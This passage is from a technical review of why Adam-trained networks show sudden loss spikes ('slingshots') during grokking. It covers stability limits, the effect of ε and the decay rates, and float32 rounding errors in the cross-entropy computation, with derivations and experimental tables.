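In experiments, too, decay mostly postpones the problem. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs on small fully connected networks in which η fell exponentially between steps 2,000 and 5,000. Every run that was at the limit before the decay was back there afterward. In one run that had not yet reached the limit when the decay began, the preconditioned curvature came close, dropped well below, and then climbed slowly to 95% of the limit by the end.

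### Spikes in small networks

In a network, crossing the limit does not immediately raise the loss. The unstable motion starts out tiny and in one direction, and the loss can keep falling along all the others. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that would mark the start of the spike more precisely. For gradient descent, a second-order expansion of the loss gives the change over one step as

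−η·|g|² + ½·η²·gᵀHg

where H is the Hessian and g the gradient vector. The loss rises if gᵀHg/|g|², the curvature along the gradient, is greater than 2/η. This can never be larger than the top eigenvalue, so it crosses the threshold later or not at all. For Adam they use the same formula with the preconditioned Hessian, including the momentum factor. That step is a heuristic, since their exact result covers only gradient descent.

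In one test, a network with 20 hidden units learned the function sin(x) + sin(4x) from 200 points. Under Adam with the default decay rates, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian exceeded the limit ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times. In all seven cases, the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit. The curvature along the gradient gives few false alarms but almost no warning, because it exceeds the limit at roughly the point when the next step will raise the loss. The largest eigenvalue gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

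In a larger regression run, Bai and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 200 noisy examples, using full-batch Adam with η = 0.02, β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. Each input had 50 coordinates, and the target was a weighted sum of the coordinates and their squares. The preconditioned curvature passed the limit at epoch 179, five epochs before the loss began to spike. The curvature along the gradient passed the limit at epoch 184, the same epoch in which the spike began. The loss started falling again at epoch 206.

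The other measurements from this run fit the account. The largest eigenvalue of the original Hessian settled early in training, while the preconditioned curvature kept rising because v was falling. The gradient norm before the spike was about 0.01, far below the norm of √v. When the spike began, the gradient lined up with the direction of greatest curvature, as expected if motion in one unstable direction was taking over. Raising ε at epoch 184 removed the spike, which supports oversized steps as the cause.

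The timing complicates the role of β2, though. By epoch 184, a β2 of 0.999 would have lowered √v by only about 9%, even if the gradients had vanished at the start. But Adam divides by √v̂, which uses the bias-corrected estimate v̂. This early in training, v̂ falls mostly because of the correction, which in effect averages the large initial gradients over more and more steps. Late in a run, the correction has faded, so v̂ can fall only as fast as β2 allows.

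Bai and colleagues found similar sequences in small image classifiers and noisier ones in Transformers trained on text. Many of the image networks used squared loss. Its curvature does not vanish as the fit improves, unlike that of cross-entropy, the loss under which slingshots occur.

### The shape of the loss as an alternative cause

An older explanation puts the cause in the loss surface. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, proposed that training often moves through regions where a lower loss comes with a sharper curvature. They illustrate this with a function of two weights:

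f(x, y) = (50x + 200)·y² − x + 5

As long as y is near zero, gradient descent lowers the loss by increasing x. But the curvature in the y direction is 100x + 400, so the valley narrows as x increases. With η = 0.004, the curvature reaches the limit 2/η = 500 at x = 1. Beyond that point, y swings back and forth increasingly widely, and the loss rises. Once y² exceeds 1/50, the slope in the x direction changes sign, so gradient descent moves x back to where the valley is wider, and the spike ends.

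Li and colleagues also tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue in three kinds of real networks under gradient descent. The loss went up when the eigenvalue was above 2/η and down when it was below.

The quadratic example shows that a spike can occur without any change in the shape of the loss. This does not refute Li and colleagues, who studied gradient descent and did not consider adaptive optimizers. Preconditioned curvature can rise because the Hessian grows or because √v shrinks, and in the 50-dimensional run the cause was clearly the shrinking √v. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that in large networks the two causes probably act together and that their effects cannot yet be separated.

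Later results show that a slow v is not always enough to cause a spike. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026), by some of the same researchers, examines the loss ¼x⁴, whose curvature, 3x², vanishes at the minimum. Adam converges smoothly on this loss when β1 is below β2, as it is by default. The gradient still falls far below √v in these runs, but the curvature falls along with √v, so the steps remain stable. The slow v even speeds up convergence, because the growing effective learning rate compensates for the flattening slope. Spikes appear only when β1 lies between β2 and β2^0.75.

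Cross-entropy loss also flattens as it falls, which makes the lag account harder to apply to slingshots. Ma and colleagues had pointed out that this vanishing curvature might prevent oscillations, and in the simplest case it does. With one weight w and loss e^(−w), the gradient and the curvature both have magnitude e^(−w). Since v always includes the current squared gradient with weight 1 − β2, √v is at least √(1 − β2) times the gradient's magnitude. The preconditioned curvature therefore cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β2), which is about 32 at β2 = 0.999. The stability limit at η = 0.001 is 38,000, so no amount of lag makes training on this loss unstable.

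In a real network, a change in the weights that makes it more confident about some training examples makes it less confident about others. The examples' gradients can cancel while their curvatures add up, so the total curvature can be large compared with the total gradient. To measure the effect in a one-layer Transformer trained on modular division, Tang and colleagues moved the weights along Adam's preconditioned gradient shortly before a spike and recorded the loss. Very near the minimum, the loss grew roughly as the square of the distance, but at a distance on the order of 10⁻⁶ it began to grow roughly as the eleventh power. A typical Adam update at that point covered about 6 × 10⁻⁶ on the same scale, so a single step could leave the region where a quadratic describes the loss.

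This changes which settings are safe. Tang and colleagues trained six combinations of network and task with many pairs of β1 and β2, and looked for the boundary between runs with and without large recurring spikes. In all six, spikes occurred when 1 − β2 was less than some multiple of 1 − β1. On a quadratic loss, the boundary instead followed roughly the cube of 1 − β1. Their fitted curves give these boundaries for β2, above which the loss spikes:

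| β1 | Quadratic loss | Transformer on modular division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.987 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.968 |

At β1 = 0.9, the quadratic predicts no recurring spikes for β2 = 0.98, a common setting in grokking experiments, but the Transformer's boundary puts that setting far inside the spiking region. β1 = β2 = 0.99 also falls on the spiking side for the Transformer, which conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that equal decay rates are the most stable choice. This may be because Ma and colleagues used squared loss, while all six of Tang and colleagues' settings used some form of cross-entropy.

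When Tang and colleagues replaced the quadratic with a steeper loss, a power of |x| greater than 2, the boundary became nearly linear, as it is in the networks, and the exponents they had measured in the networks gave approximately the right slope. They derived one edge of the spiking region mathematically, but the edge that corresponds to real networks is still an empirical fit. Their results support Bai and colleagues on the importance of the two decay rates, and Li and colleagues on the importance of the loss surface.

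### Slingshots without a lag

The hardest case for the lag account is that Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots even with β1 and β2 both at zero, where v has no memory and so cannot lag. They trained their four-layer network on the synthetic points with many combinations of the two decay rates. Most combinations produced slingshots, a few did not, and runs with β2 = 0 and β1 above 0.2 diverged. Ma and colleagues' map would suggest this divergence, since v has a much shorter memory than m in those runs.

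With β1 = β2 = 0, Adam has no memory. The first-moment estimate is the current gradient, √v is its absolute value, and the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·g/(|g| + ε)

When the second-moment estimate has no memory, the denominator cannot lag behind the gradient, so the two cannot decouple. Bai and colleagues therefore expect Adam only to oscillate in this limit, without severe spikes. This is correct for a quadratic, but the slingshots in the memoryless run show that it does not hold for every network.

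The stability limit can still help explain the spikes. When gradients fall far below ε, the memoryless update becomes gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε. Thilak and colleagues show that on a quadratic loss, this update is guaranteed to converge only if the largest curvature is below 2ε/η. For these runs, they report ε as 10⁻⁸ in the text but 10⁻⁶ in the figure captions, so with η = 0.001 the limit is either 0.00002 or 0.002. Even a very flat loss can have curvature above that limit. The weights then move away from the minimum until their gradients exceed ε, after which each weight moves by nearly η per step.

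On a quadratic, the result would be a small oscillation. On a surface like the one Tang and colleagues measured, where the loss climbs steeply a tiny distance from the minimum, steps of size η in thousands of weights at once could cause a spike. This explanation remains untested, and their map of decay rates starts at β1 = 0.8, so it does not cover the memoryless case. The memoryless cycles could also be a different instability with a similar curve, which is hard to rule out because the definition of a slingshot has no numerical criteria.

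A slow v is enough to cause spikes on a quadratic and is a well-supported cause of them in regression networks, but slingshots can occur without it. The lag account also doesn't explain what disturbs a classifier that already fits every training example with near certainty. Exponential growth has to start from some small displacement along an unstable direction, which the theory assumes is already present.

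## Epsilon and the step taken when a vanished gradient returns

Late in a slingshot run, gradients can become so small that √v falls below ε. ε then determines how strongly Adam amplifies the remaining gradient, and it can also determine how far the weights move when a larger gradient returns.

### The cap on the effective learning rate

The effective learning rate, η/(√v + ε), cannot exceed η/ε. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this cap is 100,000. The rate is half the cap when √v equals ε, and 91% of it when √v is a tenth of ε. If gradients drop to zero while √v is 0.001, √v takes about 1,100 steps to reach 10⁻⁸ with β2 = 0.98 and 23,000 with β2 = 0.999.

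When gradients are far below ε, Adam no longer normalizes the step. Halving the gradient then halves the step, as in gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000. Liu and colleagues imitated this state when they switched from Adam to gradient descent.

The limit of 2ε/η that Thilak and colleagues give for Adam without memory (β1 = β2 = 0) follows from a single step. For one weight with loss ½·a·w², that step gives

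wₜ₊₁ = [1 − ηa/(a·|wₜ| + ε)]·wₜ

The fraction is largest near the minimum, where it approaches ηa/ε. If ηa/ε is below 2, the bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so every step brings the weight closer to zero. Convergence is therefore certain if

a < 2ε/η

With many weights, the largest curvature takes the place of a. At η = 0.001, the curvature limit is 0.00002 for ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for ε = 10⁻⁵. Gradient descent with the same learning rate would be stable up to a curvature of 2,000.

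Crossing the limit is not enough to produce a loss spike, because above it the weight only hops back and forth across the minimum, as it does with RMSProp. Thilak and colleagues conjectured that a small ε requires a deep network to find a minimum with very low curvature, and that a slingshot happens when the network fails to find one.

A rough estimate suggests that a network could exceed such a limit even late in training, when cross-entropy is very flat. Along the last layer's weights, the curvature of one example's loss is about the residual probability r times the squared length of the example's feature vector. If r is 10⁻⁷ and the feature vector has length 100, roughly what Liu and colleagues observed, the curvature is 0.001. Averaging over ten classes might lower it to 0.0001, which is still above the limit for ε = 10⁻⁸ and far below the one for ε = 10⁻⁵. But momentum with β1 = 0.9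 raises both limits 19-fold, to 0.00038 and 0.38, so at ε = 10⁻⁸ the estimate is too close to the limit to tell whether the network would exceed it.

### What happens when epsilon is larger

If small values of ε cause slingshots, raising ε should remove them. Thilak and colleagues tested this on modular division, changing only ε. Runs with smaller ε went through more slingshot cycles and grokked earlier. With the largest value, 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 updates. Every run that grokked also had slingshots.

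They extended the sweep to other arithmetic tasks and training set sizes. Slingshots again disappeared at higher ε, although some runs had slingshots and did not grok. Liu and colleagues later found that ε = 10⁻⁶ made loss spikes less frequent and ε = 10⁻⁵ eliminated them. The table combines the two groups' results, all at η = 0.001. The third column gives the limit from the quadratic example, and the fourth comes from a toy calculation explained below.

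| ε | Cap η/ε | Curvature limit 2ε/η | Steps for the toy weight to reach 16 | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 | 0.00002 | 16,000 | Yes |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 17,000 | Yes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.002 | 25,000 | Fewer |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.02 | 105,000 | None |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.2 | 905,000 | None |

Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the lower cap, which weakens Adam's amplification of a returning gradient. But a larger ε also slows training before any gradient returns. In the toy problem with a single weight and loss e^(−w), Adam moves the weight by about η·e^(−w)/(e^(−w) + ε) per step. If w starts at zero, it satisfies

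w + ε·(e^w − 1) ≈ ηt

after t steps. A value of 16 corresponds roughly to the logit margin at which rounding errors set in with float32 numbers. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ delays this point from step 16,000 to step 105,000.

The sweep shows that slingshots on these tasks depend on a small ε, but it cannot separate these two effects to explain why. It also doesn't establish whether the network at ε = 10⁻⁵ failed to generalize because it had no slingshots or because it was learning too slowly. The delay alone may not explain the missing slingshots, since the toy weight passes 16 long before step 500,000 even at ε = 10⁻⁵.

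Calculations like this one are also risky because changing ε changes the later gradients too. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) held the gradients from a real training run fixed and calculated how a 10,000-fold change in ε would affect one rare row of weights. In real runs with the changed ε, the row kept 5 to 11 times more of its movement than the calculation predicted. The test covered only one row, in training with a warmup and a decaying learning rate, but it is a reason to distrust exact predictions that treat ε purely as a limit on step size.

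Bai and colleagues avoided slower training by changing ε only at the moment of the spike. In their 50-dimensional regression run, setting ε to 0.1 lowered the cap from 2 million to 0.2 and removed the spike. With that cap, training is stable at any curvature below 190, according to the stability formula with momentum.

Using the larger ε from the start also worked, as did stopping v from falling below 0.01, but both could slow convergence. The two measures are nearly the same, since a floor of 0.01 on v keeps √v at 0.1 or more. The larger ε worked by keeping the denominator large enough when √v became too small. These results provide little evidence about the cap of η/ε at default settings, because √v in this run was still far above the default ε of 10⁻⁸.

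No single value of ε separates safe from unsafe training. Thilak and colleagues found that ε = 10⁻⁵ eliminated slingshots on division, but on the synthetic points, a run with the same value went through a slingshot and reached the best validation accuracy. A universal boundary would be surprising, since the limit of 2ε/η has to be compared with a curvature that depends on the network and the data.

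A large ε doesn't rule out grokking either. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) found that AdamW worked best on modular arithmetic with ε near 10⁻⁴, a value at which Thilak and colleagues had seen no slingshots. In its main example, the generalizing solution had a curvature 721 times the initial stability limit. It argues that gradient noise first has to raise √v, over about 200,000 steps, until the updates are small enough for the network to settle there, whereas in a slingshot the instability starts because √v falls.

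### How a gradient can vanish and return

The clearest case comes from networks trained on sparse parity with hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. The correct answer y is coded as 1 or −1, and for a network output f the loss is

max(0, 1 − y·f)

This is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. If a network fits all its training examples this well, the loss and the gradient are zero throughout a region of weight space around it.

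Inside this region, m fades within a few dozen steps, while v decays more slowly. With AdamW, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even though the gradient is zero. At η = 0.01 and the usual λ = 0.01, each weight shrinks by 0.01% per step and would halve in about 6,900 steps. Over the same period, √v falls by a factor of 32 at β2 = 0.999.

Eventually the weights are so small that some training example no longer meets the margin of 1. The weights have reached the edge of the region, and a gradient g returns. Since m and v have almost vanished, they become

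m ≈ (1 − β1)·g and v ≈ (1 − β2)·g²

The first step therefore has size η(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2). With the default decay rates this is √10·η, or about 3.2η, which is the exceptional step that Kingma and Ba described. Bias correction doesn't shorten it, because the correction factors are close to 1 by this point in training.

Weight decay brought the weights to the edge by shrinking them, so the returning gradient pushes them outward again and the weight norm surges. In the sparse-parity runs, the norm's largest increases came during the slingshots.

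The gradient has to return late enough for v to have decayed. If √v is still a tenth of the new gradient, the first step is only 0.95η, compared with 3.0η if √v is a hundredth of it. With β2 = 0.999, √v takes about 9,200 steps to fall by a factor of 100. One hinge-loss run had three slingshots, but the gradient and m also jumped two other times without causing one, possibly because v had not yet fallen far enough.

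The cap of η/ε hardly matters here. An example that violates the hinge-loss margin immediately produces a sizable gradient, and v includes that gradient in the same step, which makes √v much larger than 10⁻⁸. The step is large because m takes in 10% of the new gradient while √v takes in only about 3% of it.

### The next dozen steps

The steps can keep growing after the first one. Suppose m and v start at zero and the same gradient g arrives n times in a row. Then m is (1 − β1ⁿ)·g and v is (1 − β2ⁿ)·g², so the nth step has size

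η·(1 − β1ⁿ)/√(1 − β2ⁿ)

The table shows this size in multiples of η for β1 = 0.9. A steady gradient normally gives steps of size 1.

| Step after the gradient returns | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.99 | β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.06 |
| Largest step | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| Total over 12 steps | 68 | 22 | 10 |

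At β2 = 0.999, the steps peak at about 6.6η on the twelfth step. By then each weight has moved by 68η, or 0.68 at the learning rate of 0.01 used in the sparse-parity runs. These figures assume perfectly aligned gradients, and real gradients don't stay that way. If each gradient were independent of the last, m and √v would grow at about the same rate and the steps would stay near 3.2η for a while. In the sparse-parity runs, successive gradients tended to point in similar directions, so the true growth in step size probably lies between these two cases.

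At β2 = 0.95, the steps peak around step 20 and never exceed 1.1η. Over the first dozen steps, the weights move slightly less than they would under a steady gradient. Yet Thilak and colleagues found slingshots at β2 = 0.95 in Vision Transformers, convolutional networks and even linear networks. So a step several times larger than η can help cause a slingshot but isn't necessary for one.

The sparse-parity network also had slingshots at β2 = 0.99, where the first step is exactly η. They appeared smaller but more frequent, as one would expect if v decays and reacts faster.

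Liu and colleagues did a similar calculation for cross-entropy with β2 = 0.95. Before a spike, the average gradient signal was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. When the correct-class gradient returned, it was at least 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. These values make m about 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ and √v about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the step is 0.0004 at η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The measured last-layer updates agreed, clustering around 0.0004 and −0.0004 at the spike, up from an average of about 0.00001. Liu and colleagues report similar agreement at β2 = 0.999 and 0.9.

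The calculation explains the step at the spike better than it explains the 40-fold jump. With a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, it gives a step of 0.00023 before the spike, more than 20 times the measured average. Perhaps the earlier gradients kept changing sign and mostly canceled out in m.

Here ε does matter, because the returning gradient is so small. With the same numbers, the first step is 0.000014 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and only 0.0000015 at ε = 10⁻⁵. This agrees well with the reported finding that spikes became rarer at ε = 10⁻⁶ and vanished at ε = 10⁻⁵.

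A step of 0.0004 is less than half of η, and Adam routinely takes steps of that size early in training. The damage must therefore depend on where the network is in weight space when the gradient returns. Thousands of weights suddenly move together, and Tang and colleagues found in a Transformer that the loss near a late minimum can rise very steeply within a distance smaller than one update.

### Resetting the optimizer state

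If the old optimizer state makes the first steps too large, resetting it just before a slingshot should reduce the loss spike. One sparse-parity experiment with cross-entropy loss tested this by repeating a run that had slingshots, using the same random seed, and resetting AdamW's m, v and step count to zero shortly before each slingshot. The spikes in training and test loss became much smaller but did not disappear.

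A reset still protects the weight even though it lowers v further, because it also sets the step count to zero, which switches bias correction back on. If the gradient returns on the first step after a reset, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so the weight moves by η instead of 3.2η.

The reset's protection weakens as the step count grows. At β2 = 0.999, if the gradients stay at zero after the reset, the first step when they return is still about η on step 100 but 2.5η on step 1,000. This is consistent with the experiment, where a single reset prevented slingshots only temporarily and training needed several.

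The remaining spikes have at least two possible causes. Moving thousands of weights by η = 0.01 in one step may be enough to disturb a network this small. The reset itself may also cause spikes, because for one step Adam moves every weight by nearly η, however small its gradient, as long as the gradient is well above ε. Because the experiment reset all three quantities together, it cannot separate their contributions, but it does support the idea that the optimizer state is a large part of the problem.

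The hinge-loss explanation applies only partly to these cross-entropy runs. Cross-entropy loss is never exactly zero, so the gradient keeps pushing the weights outward while weight decay pulls them inward. But late in training the gradient was small enough for v to decay exponentially. The slingshots again came with a jump in the gradient and unusually large steps toward a higher weight norm.

### Why this does not explain runs without weight decay

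Without weight decay, nothing would carry the weights to the edge of a zero-gradient region. After the gradient disappears, the remaining momentum moves each weight at most about the distance of nine ordinary steps. The older form of weight decay doesn't help either, because its penalty feeds into m and v. Both can then vanish only where the penalty and the loss gradient cancel, and the weights barely move there.

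This fits the absence of slingshots in the sparse-parity runs without AdamW's weight decay. It does not fit the slingshots in the main slingshot experiments, which used no weight decay, or those at β1 = β2 = 0, where a returning gradient cannot produce a step larger than η.

Barron and colleagues describe a similar final step in runs without weight decay, in which Adam divides a restored gradient by a √v that has decayed too far. They attribute the gradient's earlier disappearance to a rounding error in the loss.

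## Rounding errors in the loss computation as the trigger of slingshots

In exact arithmetic, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks smoothly as a classifier becomes more confident, but never reaches zero. In float32, part of the gradient becomes exactly zero once the margin is large enough, and abruptly becomes nonzero again if the margin shrinks. Barron et al. and Liu et al. both attribute slingshots to this rounding error, but describe different ways it leads to the loss spike.

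### Absorption and Softmax Collapse

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits. The format stores the scale separately from the digits, so it can represent very small numbers, but a small number can be lost when it is added to a much larger one. For example, the next float32 number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. If the exact sum of 1 and a small positive number lies less than halfway to that next number, the computer rounds it back to 1. The small number then has no effect, which is called an absorption error.

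Cross-entropy contains such an addition. Exponentials above about e⁸⁸ overflow in float32, so standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all the logits. When the network classifies an example correctly, the correct class then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the wrong classes contribute very little. With logits of 18, 0 and 0, the sum should be 1 + 2e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.00000003. Float32 rounds it to exactly 1, so the correct class gets a probability of 1 and the loss is exactly 0.

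| Gradient | Exact | float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logit | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Each wrong logit | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum over classes | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* named this error Softmax Collapse. The wrong-class gradients survive because each equals that class's probability, e⁻¹⁸ divided by 1, which is computed without adding anything to 1. According to Barron and colleagues, these gradients stay nonzero until the margin reaches about 88.

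For a collapse in float32, the correct logit must lead by more than 24·ln 2, or about 16.6, a threshold Barron and colleagues call the precision cliff. The residual probability r is then below 6 × 10⁻⁸. Liu and colleagues use 23·ln 2, or about 15.9, which does not account for rounding to the nearest representable number. The cliff is at 5.5 in bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits, and at 36.7 in float64.

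The margin compares the correct class with all the wrong classes together. In modular division with 97 possible answers, if the wrong logits are equal, the correct logit must lead them by about 21 before the loss rounds to zero. Near that threshold, the order of addition also matters. If the logits are 17, 0 and 0, the two small terms change the sum when the software adds them to each other first, but are lost to rounding when it adds them to 1 one at a time. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that a simple rewrite of PyTorch's log-softmax function let networks keep learning after the loss had reached exactly zero.

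Softmax Collapse can stop a network from learning. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* trained a small MLP on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the collapsed examples at every epoch. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. To test whether the missing gradient was responsible, the paper multiplied the correct logit by zero at every step from epoch 6,000 onward in a network that was generalizing, and learning stopped there too. This is a rough imitation of collapse, because setting the correct logit to zero also changes the loss and every wrong-class gradient.

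A later experiment found the opposite effect on generalization. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) held the weight norm fixed during training and compared float32 with float64. At a norm of 62, no examples collapsed and the network grokked after 12,000 to 13,000 steps in both formats. At a norm of 68, the collapse rate in float32 was 31% and the network grokked after about 25,000 steps, but in float64 it had not grokked by step 60,000. Rounding error can therefore move a network toward or away from a solution that generalizes.

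*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* speculated that collapse might lead to slingshots because zero gradients shrink v until one large update moves the network out of full collapse. Liu and colleagues instead studied the wrong-class gradients, which keep moving the weights after the collapse.

### Numerical Feature Inflation

Let the last layer have one weight vector W_k for each of K classes, and let h be the feature vector that an example produces just before that layer. The logit for class k is W_k·h, and the gradient for W_k is

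(p_k − y_k)·h

where p_k is the predicted probability, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The brackets add up to zero across classes. Gradient descent therefore cannot move the mean classifier weight W̄, the average of the K weight vectors.

When an example collapses, the correct class's bracket becomes 0 instead of −r, while the other brackets still add up to r. The gradients now sum to r·h. If a batch has equally many examples of each class and r is about the same for all of them, one step of gradient descent changes the mean classifier weight by

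ΔW̄ = −(ηr/K)·h̄

where h̄ is the mean feature, the average of h over the batch. Many networks produce their features with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so h̄ cannot average out to zero. W̄ then drifts steadily in the direction opposite to h̄.

The features drift as well. The gradient with respect to h is the sum of (p_k − y_k)·W_k over all classes. Each W_k consists of W̄ and a part specific to its class. In exact arithmetic W̄ cancels out of the sum, but after a collapse a term r·W̄ remains. Averaged over classes, the class-specific parts roughly cancel, which leaves

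Δh̄ = −ηr·W̄

W̄ already points away from h̄, so moving the features away from W̄ makes h̄ longer. A longer h̄ makes W̄ drift faster, which in turn lengthens h̄ faster. Liu and colleagues call this feedback loop Numerical Feature Inflation. In the long run, W̄ approaches −h̄/√K, and both vectors grow at every step by the factor

1 + ηr/√K

This growth is exponential only if r stays nearly constant. If r falls like 1/t, where t is the step count, the growth is polynomial. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why ResNet18 shows no slingshots.

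Softmax does not counteract the drift, because it depends only on the differences between logits, and the product W̄·h̄ is part of every logit and lowers them all equally. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, h̄ grew slowly until most examples had collapsed and rapidly afterward. W̄ and h̄ came to point in almost exactly opposite directions, and eventually even the correct-class logits were far below zero.

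The theory matches these measurements well, but the growth factor shows how much it relies on Adam. With ten classes, η = 0.001 and r = 6 × 10⁻⁸ (the largest value for a collapsed example), gradient descent would need about 37 billion steps to double W̄. With Adam's effective learning rate at its cap of 100,000, doubling would take about 370 steps. The loop can therefore matter in a 10,000-step run only after Adam has amplified the tiny gradients.

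Adam also weakens the derivation. It divides each weight's gradient by that weight's own √v, so the updates for different classes need not cancel even if the gradients do. The updates approximately cancel when √v is far below ε for all the weights, because the weights then share the same effective learning rate. Before that point, W̄ can drift without any rounding error.

The proof makes two further idealizations. It treats the features as if gradient descent could move them directly, although they change only through the earlier layers' weights. It also assumes neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach after long training, in which all the features of a class are nearly identical, the class averages are evenly spaced around their common mean, and each classifier weight lines up with its class.

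### How the correct-class gradient returns

For the inflation to produce a loss spike, some collapsed examples must fall back below the cliff. Liu and colleagues argue that examples with a larger r move faster along h̄, since the drift is proportional to r. The features within a class then spread out until they differ about as much as features from different classes. At that point, updates can reduce the margins of outlying examples even as they push the class averages apart.

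This is the least secure step of their theory. Liu and colleagues derive the feedback loop by assuming that the drift is perpendicular to all the directions that separate the classes, so moving an example along the drift cannot change its margin. They say that this approximation fails once the drift dominates, which is plausible, but they don't derive when it fails or which examples lose their margin.

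Barron and colleagues explain the same oversized Adam step without exponential growth. In their account, the gradients nearly vanish once every example in a batch has crossed the cliff, and v decays. Weight decay or the remaining wrong-class updates then pull a few examples back, which leads to the oversized step. This explanation requires fewer assumptions, but it doesn't predict the rapid growth of h̄ that Liu and colleagues measured.

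Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.0004 for this step follows one weight, whose gradient jumps from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. They print the update as η·m/√(v + ε), with ε inside the square root. With their values for m and √v, that formula gives a step of 0.00000015, far too small to matter. Standard Adam adds ε after taking the root, which gives

0.001·(1.46 × 10⁻⁸)/(2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) = 0.0004

This matches the reported value. Starting the calculation from a gradient of 6 × 10⁻⁸, its size exactly at the cliff, barely changes the result. The same calculation predicts steps of 0.0003 at β2 = 0.9 and 0.001 at β2 = 0.999.

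The updates grew 40- to 50-fold from one epoch to the next, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing. A 40-fold larger step is consistent with a returning gradient. The one-weight calculation agrees with the data, but it is less conclusive than this agreement suggests because its "before" value is an average over all examples, while 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ is the gradient of a single example's logit. With the loss averaged over 200 training images, one returning example would contribute only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, multiplied by the relevant feature. Either the features are large enough to make up the difference, or many examples return at nearly the same time. The first few to return might move the weights enough to pull others below the cliff.

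A returning gradient can enlarge the step even when Adam uses only the current gradient. With β1 = β2 = 0, the same jump in the gradient raises the step from 0.00023 to 0.00092. This could account for the slingshots that Thilak and colleagues saw at those settings, but the increase is only fourfold, and nobody has checked whether float64 removes the spikes in those runs.

### What removes the spikes

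Liu and colleagues tested their theory by changing one part of training at a time. The runs had no weight decay. In the table, "spikes" means late, slingshot-type spikes.

| Change | What it targets | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in float64, weights in float32 | Absorption in the loss | None |
| Subtracting the mean from each example's logit gradients | Gradients that fail to cancel | None |
| Batch normalization just before the last layer | The mean feature | None |
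| Batch normalization only in earlier layers | Earlier activations | Yes |
| Layer normalization just before the last layer | Differences in feature length | Yes, and sooner |
| Label smoothing | Unlimited confidence | None of this type, but others appear |
| Keeping all logits within 100 of the largest | Numbers too small for float32 | Yes |
| Switching to gradient descent at η = 100,000 | Adam's memory and per-weight scaling | One, followed by divergence |

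The float64 result is the most direct evidence. Only the calculation from logits to loss used the higher precision, while the weights and features stayed in float32. This result places the cause in the loss computation rather than in rounding errors elsewhere in the network.

In 2023, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* had already recommended using float64 to avoid slingshots. Liu and colleagues also credit *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) with finding that float64 helps, but that paper only repeats the recommendation and trains in float32 to save computation.

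Barron and colleagues removed the spikes without extra precision. Standard software computes the correct logit's gradient as

1/(1 + e^(−margin)) − 1

They replaced this with the algebraically identical

−e^(−margin)/(1 + e^(−margin))

At a large margin, the standard formula for the correct-class gradient subtracts 1 from a probability that has already rounded to 1, so the result is zero. The replacement formula keeps the small term in the numerator, where it isn't lost to rounding. The code adds up the wrong-class gradients and reverses the sign, so the gradients across all classes sum to zero by construction. With this change the spikes disappeared in float32, which shows that float64 had worked by avoiding this rounding error rather than through some other benefit of higher precision.

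They also checked whether the failure moves when the cliff does. Under strong weight decay, the margin should stop growing at a level set by ε. At equilibrium the normalized gradient step balances weight decay:

g/(|g| + ε) + λw = 0

Late in training, |g| is far below ε, so this requires |g| ≈ ελ|w|. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−margin), which puts the final margin near ln(1/ε). Barron and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1 and measured the following final margins:

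| ε | Predicted margin | bfloat16 (cliff 5.5) | float32 (cliff 16.6) | float64 (cliff 36.7) | Corrected loss, all formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 5.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 5.6 | 15.1 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 5.8 | 12.7 | 30.1 | 36.8 |

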